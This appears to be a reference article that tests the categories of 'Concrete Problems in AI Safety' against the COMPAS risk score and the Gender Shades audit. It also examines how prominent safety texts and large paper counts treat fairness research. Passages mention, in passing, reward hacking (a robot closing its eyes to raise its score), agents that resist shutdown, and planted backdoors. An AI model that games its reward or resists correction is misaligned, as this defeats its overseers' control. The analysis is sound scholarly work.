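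Human review makes a system's advice safer when the reviewer can spot mistakes. A speech recognizer's user can usually see that a transcript is nonsense. A judge looking at a score of 8 cannot see whether it is mistaken, because Northpointe kept the calculation secret and the outcome it predicts lies up to two years ahead. If the judge responds by sending the defendant to prison, the defendant loses the chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble. A single county can score thousands of people a year, so the harm from bad advice can accumulate.

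*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did qualify its claim that systems which only make recommendations have limited potential to cause harm. It included the words "typically" and "relatively", and its example was speech systems. Elsewhere the paper warned that a classifier might give a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags it for a human to inspect, so it evidently recognized that advice can be harmful. But the claim helped to justify concentrating on autonomous agents, and as a general statement about advice it was wrong about one of the most widely used risk scores in American courts.

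### Raji and Dobbe's real cases

Raji and Dobbe answered the paper in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", which compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases: crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars, the Netflix Prize (a contest to improve film recommendations) and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors. They wrote it for Machine Learning in Real Life, a 2020 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and released it as a preprint in the winter of 2023–24.

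"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" found that the 2016 vocabulary captured a range of the problems that arise when people put AI systems to use. But it objected that this vocabulary describes a system departing from its designer's intent, and argued that a fuller understanding needs a wider, sociotechnical frame. It called for applying that frame to safety mechanisms as well as to the systems themselves, since both succeed or fail in particular workplaces and among particular people.

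In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was there to take over in an emergency, was not watching the road. An engineer could use the 2016 categories to describe the software's part in the crash. But explaining why the human backup also failed requires asking how Uber trained and supervised its operators, and how long a person can be expected to watch a machine that mostly drives itself.

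Two of the other cases, Netflix's algorithm and IBM's, are relevant to the sentence about advice because both made recommendations and left the decision to someone else. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but a patient may die from a bad cancer treatment. The harm that advice can do therefore depends on the decision it informs, which a classification based on autonomy alone leaves out.

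Raji and Dobbe's cases include neither COMPAS nor Gender Shades. Ignorance cannot explain the omission, because the references in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) include a 2019 paper that Raji wrote with Buolamwini on what happens when auditors publicly name companies whose products perform unequally. Raji, a critic of safety research who had worked on this kind of audit, wrote about AI accidents without mentioning the best-known example. This is a reason not to read too much into a missing citation. It also shows that the method claim doesn't depend on bias cases, because a safety writer could have met Raji and Dobbe's demand for real failures by citing car crashes.

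Dobbe, who trained in control engineering and was one of the AI Now Institute's first postdoctoral researchers, has continued to make the argument. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) directs it at the International AI Safety Report.

### COMPAS in the 2016 categories

Raji and Dobbe's exercise can be repeated with the two bias cases. COMPAS uses arrests as a stand-in for crime. In its guide for practitioners, Northpointe says the score forecasts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years. But ProPublica reports that in its 2009 study of the score's accuracy, the company counted arrests that were serious enough for fingerprinting and led to a charge.

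"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) explains, under reward hacking, that designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward an imperfect substitute. In one example, a robot's reward depends on how much mess it can see. Using arrests to measure crime is roughly the same problem, and the paper's scheme would class it as a fault in the objective function.

The comparison fails at the next step because reward hacking requires a system that acts to raise its own score, as the robot does by closing its eyes. COMPAS takes no action of its own. Uneven policing can make its risk scores misleading even though nothing has exploited the gap between arrests and crime. Scalable oversight doesn't fit well either. That problem assumes people could find the right answer if they spent enough time on each case, but a Broward official could not learn which offenses went undetected, however long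 they spent.

The scores could also create a feedback loop. According to Northpointe's guide, people with medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than people with low ones. Closer supervision may uncover more offenses, which would seem to confirm the scores, much as larger type made popular advertisements more popular. ProPublica's figures can't show whether this happened in Broward County, but the 2016 paper gives researchers good reason to check.

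The racial gap in false positives looks more like a negative side effect. A builder who asks only for accurate predictions is in effect indifferent to how the errors are distributed. Amodei and colleagues understood that side effects can harm bystanders. They compared them to negative externalities, the costs that one party's activity imposes on others, and wanted agents that would not damage other people's interests.

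"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed, among other remedies, penalizing a system for changing the world, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The rationale was that a random change is more likely to be bad than good because the environment is "already pretty good according to our preferences". That is a safe assumption in a tidy office, but in a criminal court, doing nothing means leaving judges to decide without the COMPAS score, and many people who object to COMPAS think those decisions were already unfair. A penalty on change would protect whatever disparities already existed. The designer also can't avoid the problem the way a robot can avoid a vase. Because rearrest rates differ between Black and white defendants, Chouldechova's theorem rules out equality on every measure of fairness at once, so someone has to choose which kind to give up.

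The 2016 categories assume one designer with one goal, so they don't help identify who made the decisions that mattered. With COMPAS, those decisions were split among several people. Northpointe chose to count arrests, and Broward County chose to use the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The county also didn't use Northpointe's separate version of the test for women, which was a better instrument for them. Among people rated high risk, 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men, so a high score overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's.

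Wisconsin judges made another choice when they used the scores at sentencing. Tim Brennan, who created the score, testified in Paul Zilly's appeal that he had not designed it for that purpose, although he had gradually softened on its use in courts. ProPublica reported that he disliked the idea of COMPAS being the only evidence for a decision. Only the use of the score had changed, since the same man with the same answers could get the same score at a bail hearing and at sentencing. Distributional shift is a change in the data that go into a system, so it does not describe this case, even though people were using the system somewhere its designer had not planned for.

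*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) has two terms for what is missing here: the "framing trap", which is failing to model the whole system that matters, and the "portability trap", which is misapplying a technical solution outside the setting it was made for. The use of COMPAS at sentencing is a reasonable example of the portability trap. The paper treats both AI safety and fair machine learning as attempts to avoid the framing trap, but finds that their frame is sometimes still too narrow.

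### Gender Shades in the 2016 categories

Gender Shades fits the scheme much better. If a company trains a classifier on few photographs of women with darker skin and then sells it to customers who photograph many of them, that is distributional shift. This probably explains the audit's results, but it hasn't been proven.

The paper's mathematics applies directly. Here *p*₀ is the distribution of the training data, *p*\* is the distribution of the data the system receives in use, *x* is a photograph, and *y* is its correct label. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that performs well on *p*\* and detects when it doesn't. One method they reviewed, importance weighting, weights each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so examples that are rare in training but common in use get more influence.

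Suppose that darker-skinned women make up 4.4 percent of the training photographs and 21.3 percent of the photographs in use. These are their shares in one of the older test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined and in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Suppose also that each group's photographs are otherwise alike in training and in use. Each training photograph of a darker-skinned woman should then count 21.3/4.4 times, or about 4.8 times, and every other photograph about 0.8 times. This method assumes that photographs and labels are related in the same way in both settings, or *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). Amodei and colleagues warned that this assumption is strong and untestable, and that the weights become unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. A company with hardly any photographs of darker-skinned women would do better to collect more than to reweight the few it has.

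If women with darker skin also made up only 4.4 percent of the photographs in use, the mix of faces would not have shifted, and there would be nothing to reweight. IBM's classifier got 34.7 percent of these women wrong, but those errors would add only about 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate. The product might therefore look acceptable by the standard of good average performance on *p*\*. The fault that Gender Shades exposed can persist even when the training data match the data in use exactly, provided the people it affects are a small enough minority. To find it, a researcher has to break down the results by group, which the 2016 paper doesn't propose.

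The scheme also takes the choice of task as given. One could solve all five problems without asking whether a company should sell software that guesses people's gender from their faces at all.

### The authors' case for the robot

In 2016, the obvious alternative to the cleaning robot as an example was superintelligence. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) complained that most previous discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* itself says that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The paper thus made a version of the method claim against earlier safety writers. Olah also acknowledged that the five problems were "minor issues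 today" and would matter for future systems. He was referring to the robot's problems, not to harms such as wrongful detention based on a risk score, which the person detained would hardly have called minor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued for abstraction mainly because failures in very different systems may share a cause. A reader who sees one badly chosen objective at a time may conclude that each designer was incompetent or careless. If the same mechanism produces many of them, a researcher can look for a general remedy. An invented case lets the reader see the mechanism without first learning how Florida handles bail. It can also be turned into an experiment and repeated many times, which a real defendant's trial cannot. For side effects, the paper proposed a simulated room full of obstacles, rearranged for every run, to test whether an agent could learn to avoid damage that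 nobody had told it about.

Amodei defended this approach in a Future of Life Institute podcast (Conn's *Transcript*, 2016), calling the robot "a parable" about how subtle human preferences can be. He found the warnings of Bostrom and others thought-provoking, but he preferred problems that researchers could test and learn from in an "empirical feedback loop". He said that even Oren Etzioni, an outspoken skeptic of long-term AI risk, had praised the paper, and he attributed the praise to its concreteness.

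The host, Ariel Conn, had watched that summer's White House workshops, evidently the same four on which Crawford and Calo based their complaint about distraction. She drew almost the opposite lesson. She said that speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described problems of control, transparency and bias that would also affect more advanced systems.

Amodei also gave the critics their best piece of evidence. To explain distributional shift, he twice brought up the previous year's gorilla labels in Google Photos, which Crawford and Calo would also mention that October. He said that much of the training data showed white people, and that the software should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and been more cautious. The paper, which came out only ten weeks before Conn published the interview, doesn't mention the incident. The method claim is therefore correct for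 this problem. A real failure of the right type was available, and one of the paper's lead authors knew it well. It explains the idea at least as clearly as the paper's example of a robot that takes factory chemicals into an office.

The claim is weaker for safe exploration, since neither COMPAS nor Google Photos shows a machine doing damage by experimenting. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses robot helicopters, which are real, as an example of that problem. The claim is also weaker for systems that tamper with their own reward, because the available examples came from simulations and video games.

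The cleaning robot example involves no conflict of interests, because everyone in the office wants the floor clean and the vase intact, and a failure is bad for all of them. In Broward County, by contrast, any change to the COMPAS cutoff would have helped some people at the expense of others.

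## What leading safety texts cite, from 2016 to 2026

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out too soon after ProPublica's investigation to be a good test of the omission claim. The table below gives the results of a small check, made for this reference, of whether thirteen prominent safety texts cite Gender Shades, ProPublica's report on COMPAS or any other fairness research. The check covers only three of the thirteen reference lists in full, the latest from November 2018, so it provides evidence about the field's early literature and hardly any about what came after.

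### The sample

The texts were chosen for their prominence, which is a matter of judgment, and to cover the whole decade and several kinds of writing. Besides "Concrete Problems", they include three research agendas. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on human feedback. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examined how 29 areas of research might help humanity survive. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out open problems for machine-learning researchers.

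The earliest survey in the sample is *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. Two later surveys are *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). Three texts mainly explain what could go wrong: Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The most recent texts are Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the Singapore Consensus (2025), which lists research priorities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

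A different selection of texts might give different results. Without a matching sample from another field, it is also unclear how often computer scientists in general cited the two cases.

Texts from before May 2016 could not have cited either case, and those from before February 2018 could not have cited Gender Shades. The first cutoff excludes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities. Excluding the priorities is a loss, because Everitt and colleagues considered them the broadest of the safety agendas they compared.

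A text counts as citing fairness research only if its references include research on algorithmic discrimination. Searching for "bias" would give misleading results. In Leike and colleagues' paper, "inductive bias" means the assumptions that lead a learning system to generalize from its data in one way rather than another. Everitt and colleagues use "systematic biases" for the ways people depart from rational choice. Searching for "ProPublica" would miss some citations, because academic papers often list its report under the lead reporter, Julia Angwin.

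| Text | ProPublica | Gender Shades | Fairness research | What it does with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No | Not yet out | Six works | Names fairness as a concern and lists the works in one line |
| Everitt and colleagues, May 2018 | No | No | None | Cites a company's post on bias as an example of corporate policy |
| Leike and colleagues, November 2018 | No | No | None | Uses the word "fairness" once, for a concept an agent might learn |
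| "Human Compatible", 2019 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Not checked | Not checked | One work (provisional) | Names fairness as a value that systems should learn |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
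| "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", 2023 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey", 2023 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| "Foundational Challenges", 2024 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
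| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" marks a text whose full references the check did not cover. It implies nothing about what they contain.

A text can treat the bias cases in roughly three ways. It can be silent about them. It can make a courtesy mention, which acknowledges that fairness research exists or matters but uses none of its findings. Or it can put a finding to work, for example by changing a proposed test because of what Gender Shades showed about average error rates. None of the three texts with fully checked references does the last of these. (Some alignment writers outside the sample did, including Gabriel and Ghazavi.)

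### Silence in 2018

Everitt and colleagues, then at the Australian National University, wrote their review partly to tell newcomers what to read. They offered "an easily accessible and up-to-date collection of references" for the field and listed about 200 works. The list does not include ProPublica's report, Gender Shades or any fairness research.

Timing doesn't explain the omission. The review is dated May 22, 2018, two years after ProPublica's investigation and three months after Buolamwini and Gebru presented Gender Shades. It lists one web page as visited on May 21, so Everitt and colleagues were still adding sources the day before. They didn't restrict themselves to academic work either, citing articles from The New York Times and The Japan Times and a computer game based on the thought experiment of a machine that turns the earth into paperclips.

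The review also mentions the founding of AIES, a conference where AI ethics researchers met, and cites four papers from its first meeting. Those papers are about whether an agent will accept being shut down, talk of an AI "race", a proposed global regulator and machines that learn morals.

The review's subject better explains why it leaves out COMPAS. The review covers how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody has built yet and which Everitt and colleagues contrast with today's narrow systems. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used by a county, is very narrow, so the review can reasonably omit it.

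But the review goes beyond AGI in its last part, on public policy. Everitt and colleagues concede that AGI policy arguably doesn't exist, so they review policy on AI in general. They mention the European Union's new rules on algorithmic decisions, and they cite an IBM post called "Bias in AI" and an Intel white paper to show that companies take part in making policy. They don't explain what the bias problem was or whom it had harmed. A sentence on COMPAS would have fitted the subject of this part.

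The review by Everitt and colleagues also compared the research agendas of several safety organizations and grouped the problems they named. One group was "societal consequences", which the review described as legal, economic, political and military. It found that only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to include this group, although many of the other organizations "evidently care about the issue". Two years after ProPublica's investigation, safety researchers themselves were reporting that most of these agendas left out social effects. This supports the critics more than any single missing reference could, though it concerns the expected effects of AGI and not those of systems already in use.

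Leike and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, also did not mention the two cases, but they explained what they were leaving out. Their paper is about how to create agents that behave as their user intends. In the method they propose, a person gives feedback on what an agent does, a program called a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent then trains to get high scores from the reward model. When a task is too hard for a person to judge alone, agents trained on simpler tasks would help.

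Leike and colleagues limit their paper to "aligning a single agent to a single user". They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh those of different people, though they call these questions obviously important. The dispute over COMPAS is about these questions.

A technical paper can legitimately have a narrow scope, and this one at least points readers to the questions it excludes. It gives two references on combining many people's preferences, both from social choice theory, and none on discrimination, though its list of about 180 works includes an Isaac Asimov story, an article on military red teams and a calculation of how long it would take to watch every movie ever made.

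### Where the cases would have helped

Leaving out documented cases matters more when they would have improved the argument. Leike and colleagues rest their proposal partly on the assumption that people usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behavior. For example, a reader can tell that a novel is bad without being able to write a good one. Leike and colleagues admit that the assumption can fail for tasks with very simple outputs, such as yes-or-no questions, but give no real-world example.

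COMPAS is an exception to the assumption that judging an output is easier than producing it, because a judge cannot tell at the time whether a score is right. The paper suggests that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check than answers. Nobody in the courtroom could try this, because Northpointe kept its calculation secret. Citing the case would have shown that the exception covers decisions about people's liberty, and that the proposed fix depends on a company's willingness to explain its product.

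Everitt and colleagues' review discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do. Because people act irrationally, the system may infer the wrong goal. The review cites a proof that the system can learn nothing about people's goals from their behavior without some assumption about how they are irrational.

Prejudice poses a related problem that the review doesn't discuss. Suppose a system learned from the past decisions of judges who detained Black defendants more readily than white defendants with the same record. It might infer that the judges wanted this, and for some judges it might be right. An assumption about irrational choice would not help, because a prejudiced judge can pursue his aims consistently. Someone has to decide which patterns in those decisions the system should not learn. Fairness researchers had studied discrimination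 in historical data for years, and two of the six fairness papers cited in "Concrete Problems" are "Discrimination-aware data mining" (2008) and "Learning Fair Representations".

In other places, a reference to the bias cases would have added nothing. Everitt and colleagues devote a section to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, which neither COMPAS nor a gender classifier could illustrate. Much of the review is about agents that rewrite their own code or reason about their own future decisions, and it is reasonable to discuss those without mentioning COMPAS.

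### A sentence of support

Hendrycks and colleagues published their agenda in 2021, five years after ProPublica's investigation and three years after Gender Shades. By a provisional count, they cite one work of fairness research, in a sentence expressing support for such research. That would be less than half a percent of their references, which number at least 210.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) defines safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare or unusual events. The agenda has four parts: making systems withstand unusual conditions and attacks, monitoring them, aligning them with human values, and reducing dangers in their surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

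Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. They say that platforms designed to maximize clicks addicted many users and reduced their wellbeing, and they attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, to competitive pressure on safety. The Flash Crash is a documented algorithmic harm by any reasonable definition, so the broadest omission claim, that safety writers did not discuss such harms at all, is false of this text. For this text, the claim can only be that the documented harms discussed do not include discrimination.

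The agenda does name fairness as a value. It proposes research to help AI systems learn what people care about, including "wellbeing, fairness, and people getting what they deserve". It adds that systems used in law must understand justice and that researchers should therefore teach them the law.

The COMPAS dispute shows why that is difficult. Given Chouldechova's theorem, a system that had perfectly learned both Northpointe's and ProPublica's measures of fairness would still have needed someone to choose between them. The law would not have settled the choice either, since the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to consider the score. Hendrycks and colleagues do suggest building models that recognize when a moral question is contentious, and COMPAS would have been a good real-world test of such a model.

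Hendrycks and colleagues miss an even clearer opportunity in their discussion of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she predicts a 70 percent chance of rain. They argue that better calibration helps the people who monitor a system decide when to trust it and when to override it. Northpointe defended COMPAS on similar grounds, arguing that its scores were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. A judge who trusted the scores for that reason would have had no warning that false positive rates differed between the two groups.

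Calibration can also hide errors when nobody breaks the results down by group. Suppose a system assigns a 70 percent risk of reoffending to 100 people in each of two groups, and 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second reoffend. The overall rate is exactly 70 percent, so the system looks perfectly calibrated, but it understates the risk for the first group and overstates it for the second. Anyone monitoring the system needs to know this, whether or not they are interested in discrimination itself.

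Gender Shades is also relevant to what Hendrycks and colleagues write about rare events. Their example is stop signs, which may be tilted, partly hidden or printed on a shirt, so that a self-driving car encounters versions that were rare in its training data. Women with darker skin are common in the world but were rare in one of the older test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined. This gap in the data is a different source of failure from the unpredictable events the agenda describes, and it is easier to fix.

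The agenda also gives a hypothetical example of a facial-recognition system that controls entry to a building and has a hidden flaw that lets in an attacker wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Omitting Gender Shades is reasonable here because the passage is about flaws that attackers plant deliberately, which Gender Shades did not study.

A courtesy mention shows readers that a neighboring field exists and gives them somewhere to start. Leike and colleagues did not include one. But such a mention takes little effort, and it can make a text look more connected to fairness research than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues could have cited ten fairness papers in their sentence of support without changing their discussion of calibration.

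The agendas of 2016 and 2021 may resemble each other because Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman were authors of both. Tom Everitt was lead author of the 2018 literature review and an author of the reward-modeling paper, the two texts that don't address documented algorithmic harms. David Krueger was an author of the reward-modeling paper and of ARCHES. Because these texts come from a few small, overlapping groups of writers, they are weaker evidence about the field than unconnected texts would be.

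### Breadth, length and the years after 2022

In the early texts, subject seems to have affected whether fairness research was cited more than breadth did. Everitt and colleagues surveyed the whole field of AGI safety and cited no fairness research, while "Concrete Problems", a narrower agenda about accidents only, cited six fairness works. "Concrete Problems" dealt with the machine-learning systems of its day, where discrimination had already been found. With so few texts, though, one author's preferences could account for the whole difference.

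The check doesn't establish whether the pattern changed after 2022, because it covers none of the later reference lists in full. There are two reasons to expect a change. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 put general-purpose systems into wide use, so safety writers had many more real failures to discuss. Reports for governments also have to satisfy readers with many different concerns. Confirming a change would require checking the later lists.

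At least one later text, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cites evidence from far outside computer science. Its references include two works on the deregulation of American airlines, one of them about its effect on safety, and a criminologist's review of the evidence on deterrence. This evident willingness to learn from how people and institutions had behaved in the past would make omitting COMPAS harder to excuse, if the full reference list does not cover it.

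Anyone who completes the table should be careful with the answer "yes", because long lists produce it more easily. Suppose that each reference in a text has a probability *q* of being fairness research, independently of the others. The probability that a list of *n* references contains at least one such work is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each reference has a 1 percent chance of being to fairness research, the probability that a list includes at least one is about 39 percent for 50 references, 87 percent for 200 and more than 99.9 percent for 1,000. A survey with a thousand references would almost certainly pass, even if it focused no more on fairness than a short paper that failed. If surveys get longer over time, the table will show an improvement that may only reflect their length. The share of references to fairness research is a better measure than whether there are any, and the number of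 sentences that use a finding from it is better than either.

By that measure, "Concrete Problems" devoted 3.5 percent of its references to fairness. At the same rate, Everitt and colleagues would have cited about seven such works instead of none. The chance of citing none would be less than one in a thousand if references were independent, but writers add them in bunches. "Concrete Problems" cites all six of its fairness works in a single line, and only one of them appears elsewhere, in the introduction. The large gap in fairness references between the two texts therefore comes from about one sentence.

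A paper's reference list can be newer than its first version. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* first appeared in September 2022, but its references include a paper from a 2023 conference, so the list was evidently revised. Many safety texts come out as preprints that authors can update for years. An omission from a first version may be an oversight, but it starts to look like a choice if it survives several revisions while critics publicly complain about it.

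### What a missing citation shows

A missing citation is not evidence of ignorance. Dario Amodei evidently knew about the mislabeled faces in Google Photos, but left them out of "Concrete Problems". Leike and colleagues thank Amodei and Iason Gabriel, who later wrote about both bias cases, for feedback on their paper. Nothing in their reference list shows that they were in contact with people interested in such cases.

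A missing citation also does not show that a writer thought the harm unimportant. The writer may have thought it very important but outside the paper's subject, as Leike and colleagues said of the question of whose preferences count. Or the writer may have thought it minor without saying so. The reference list would be the same in either case, so it cannot settle the claim about priorities. Better evidence of how safety writers rank documented harms against catastrophic risk is what they say when they compare the two.

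A citation is hard to interpret. An author may cite a work after reading it closely, because a reviewer asked for it, or because everyone else cites it. In none of these cases can we tell from the citation whether the finding changed the author's mind. Critics like Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the effects of deployed systems, so a longer list of references would not have answered their criticism.

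References reliably show which works a text directs readers to, whatever its authors knew or intended. An omission therefore matters more in a literature review than in a technical proposal. Everitt and colleagues hoped their review would "help new researchers enter the field of AGI safety", and six months later Leike and colleagues recommended it to readers who wanted a more thorough survey. A student who read both papers at the end of 2018 and looked up every reference would have read well over 300 works on how AI systems can go wrong or on the techniques for building them, but no fairness research.

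## What counts of thousands of papers show

Thirteen hand-picked texts can't show how ordinary safety papers treat documented harms, but three recent studies analyze thousands of papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, traces who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of two large collections of papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) measures how often abstracts mention harm to people, and race in particular.

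All three had to decide which papers belong to safety and which to ethics, and they decided in different ways:

| Study | Papers | What put a paper in safety or ethics | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 conference papers, 2020–2025 | Keywords | Co-authorship |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,550 papers up to July 2025 | The conference, laboratory or list it came from | Topics and, in a revised version, references to the other field |
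| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 conference papers, 2020–2025 | A language model applying written definitions | Harm, race, methods and place of publication |

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including FAccT and AIES. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither field. They classified a paper with only safety keywords as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

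The network links two people if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78 percent of the authors and left 4,564. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two people from the same field. That share was 83.1 percent for the whole network, 73.5 percent for safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers' links.

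It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. The reason is that a link across the fields counts against each group separately, but only once in the total. Write *S* for the number of links within safety, *E* for those within ethics and *C* for those across. Then

*S* / (*S* + *C*) = 0.735, *E* / (*E* + *C*) = 0.682, and (*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *E* + *C*) = 0.831.

For every co-authorship link between safety and ethics, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. If the two groups were about the same size and people chose co-authors regardless of field, only about half of the links would be within a field.

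These formulas don't account for mixed authors, yet 51 percent of the 4,564 authors are mixed, while 27 percent are pure safety authors and 22 percent are pure ethics authors. A pure safety author can't be linked to a pure ethics author, because any paper they wrote together would contain a keyword that made at least one of them mixed. The links across the fields must therefore involve mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned these authors to one side or the other, but the paper doesn't explain how. It describes the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which can't be right if half the authors are mixed.

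The field labels also depend partly on the coauthorship links. Suppose two researchers have two papers each, one of which they wrote together. That paper makes up half of each one's record, so they are likely to be placed in the same field. Roytburg and Miller found that the real network was significantly more divided than networks in which they had shuffled the finished labels or rewired the links. But neither comparison removes this effect, so some of the 83.1 percent comes from the method.

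Some authors counted as mixed may use both vocabularies without being much interested in both subjects. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper about biased hiring software. Even so, half the regular authors have used both vocabularies, which makes the network hard to describe as two closed camps.

The abstract of "Mind the Gap!" adds that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the results give this figure for authors. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher can usually be linked through a chain of co-authors, and the best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from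 a few people having a great many co-authors, and hardly any from the division between safety and ethics.

Their figures for distance also show a smaller divide than the word "schism" suggests. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. The share was only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

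Co-authorship is also a poor test of the omission claim, since a safety researcher can cite Buolamwini without writing a paper with her. Roytburg and Miller chose it because, they argued, it shows collaboration most directly, while citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence. They acknowledge that their results measure social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields.

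### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018, except talk and workshop proposals. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other organizations. They first analyzed only titles and abstracts.

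Words for racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and recourse (a person's means of challenging or changing an automated decision) appeared almost exclusively in the ethics collection, and words for catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and errors on unfamiliar data almost exclusively in the safety collection. The subjects of ProPublica's investigation and Gender Shades are thus among those that most clearly distinguish ethics papers from safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned "bias in automated decision-making" 843 times, by far the most of any risk in the ethics scheme.

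The two collections also both included work on opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poorly documented data and malicious use. Both included papers about learning human values, which ethics researchers approach by asking people what they value and safety researchers often approach by training systems on human feedback. Both also covered distributional shift, the problem that Gender Shades probably illustrates. Safety researchers studied how performance declines when the data change, and ethics researchers studied the effect on fairness. A safety researcher working on this problem would have had good reason to read the fairness literature.

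Sorting papers by source puts some of them in surprising collections. The safety collection contains "Consistency Models", a 2023 paper on a method for generating images, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh meant to exclude papers that weren't about safety. A 2018 paper on making reinforcement-learning agents less greedy counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also assigned the risk categories without checking them against anyone else's judgment. The broad contrast between the collections is probably reliable, but the exact counts are less so.

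Catastrophe was a minor subject even in the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned the safety scheme's label for "suboptimal modeling choices" 282 times, compared with 37 times for recursive self-improvement and 34 for agents that resist being shut down.

Silva and Oduro found the same pattern in the main programs of ten conferences, where they classed 2,182 papers as safety research. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 percent. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about scheming and deception, control of untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

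That number is probably too low as a measure of interest in catastrophe. Each paper was counted under one main subject, so a red-teaming paper about biological weapons would count only as red-teaming. The count also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much safety work appears. Many interpretability researchers hope their work will eventually help prevent a catastrophe, even if their abstracts don't mention it.

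Still, the 28 papers are some evidence against the complaint that thoughts of extinction distract researchers from present harms. If that were happening at these conferences, there would probably be many more papers on extinction. The programs contain mostly technical research on language models, which leaves out both COMPAS and bioweapons.

The gap between the two fields' topics may also be narrowing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of the two collections year by year and found that the safety papers had become more similar to the ethics papers. They warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools, which make prose more uniform, could explain some of this.

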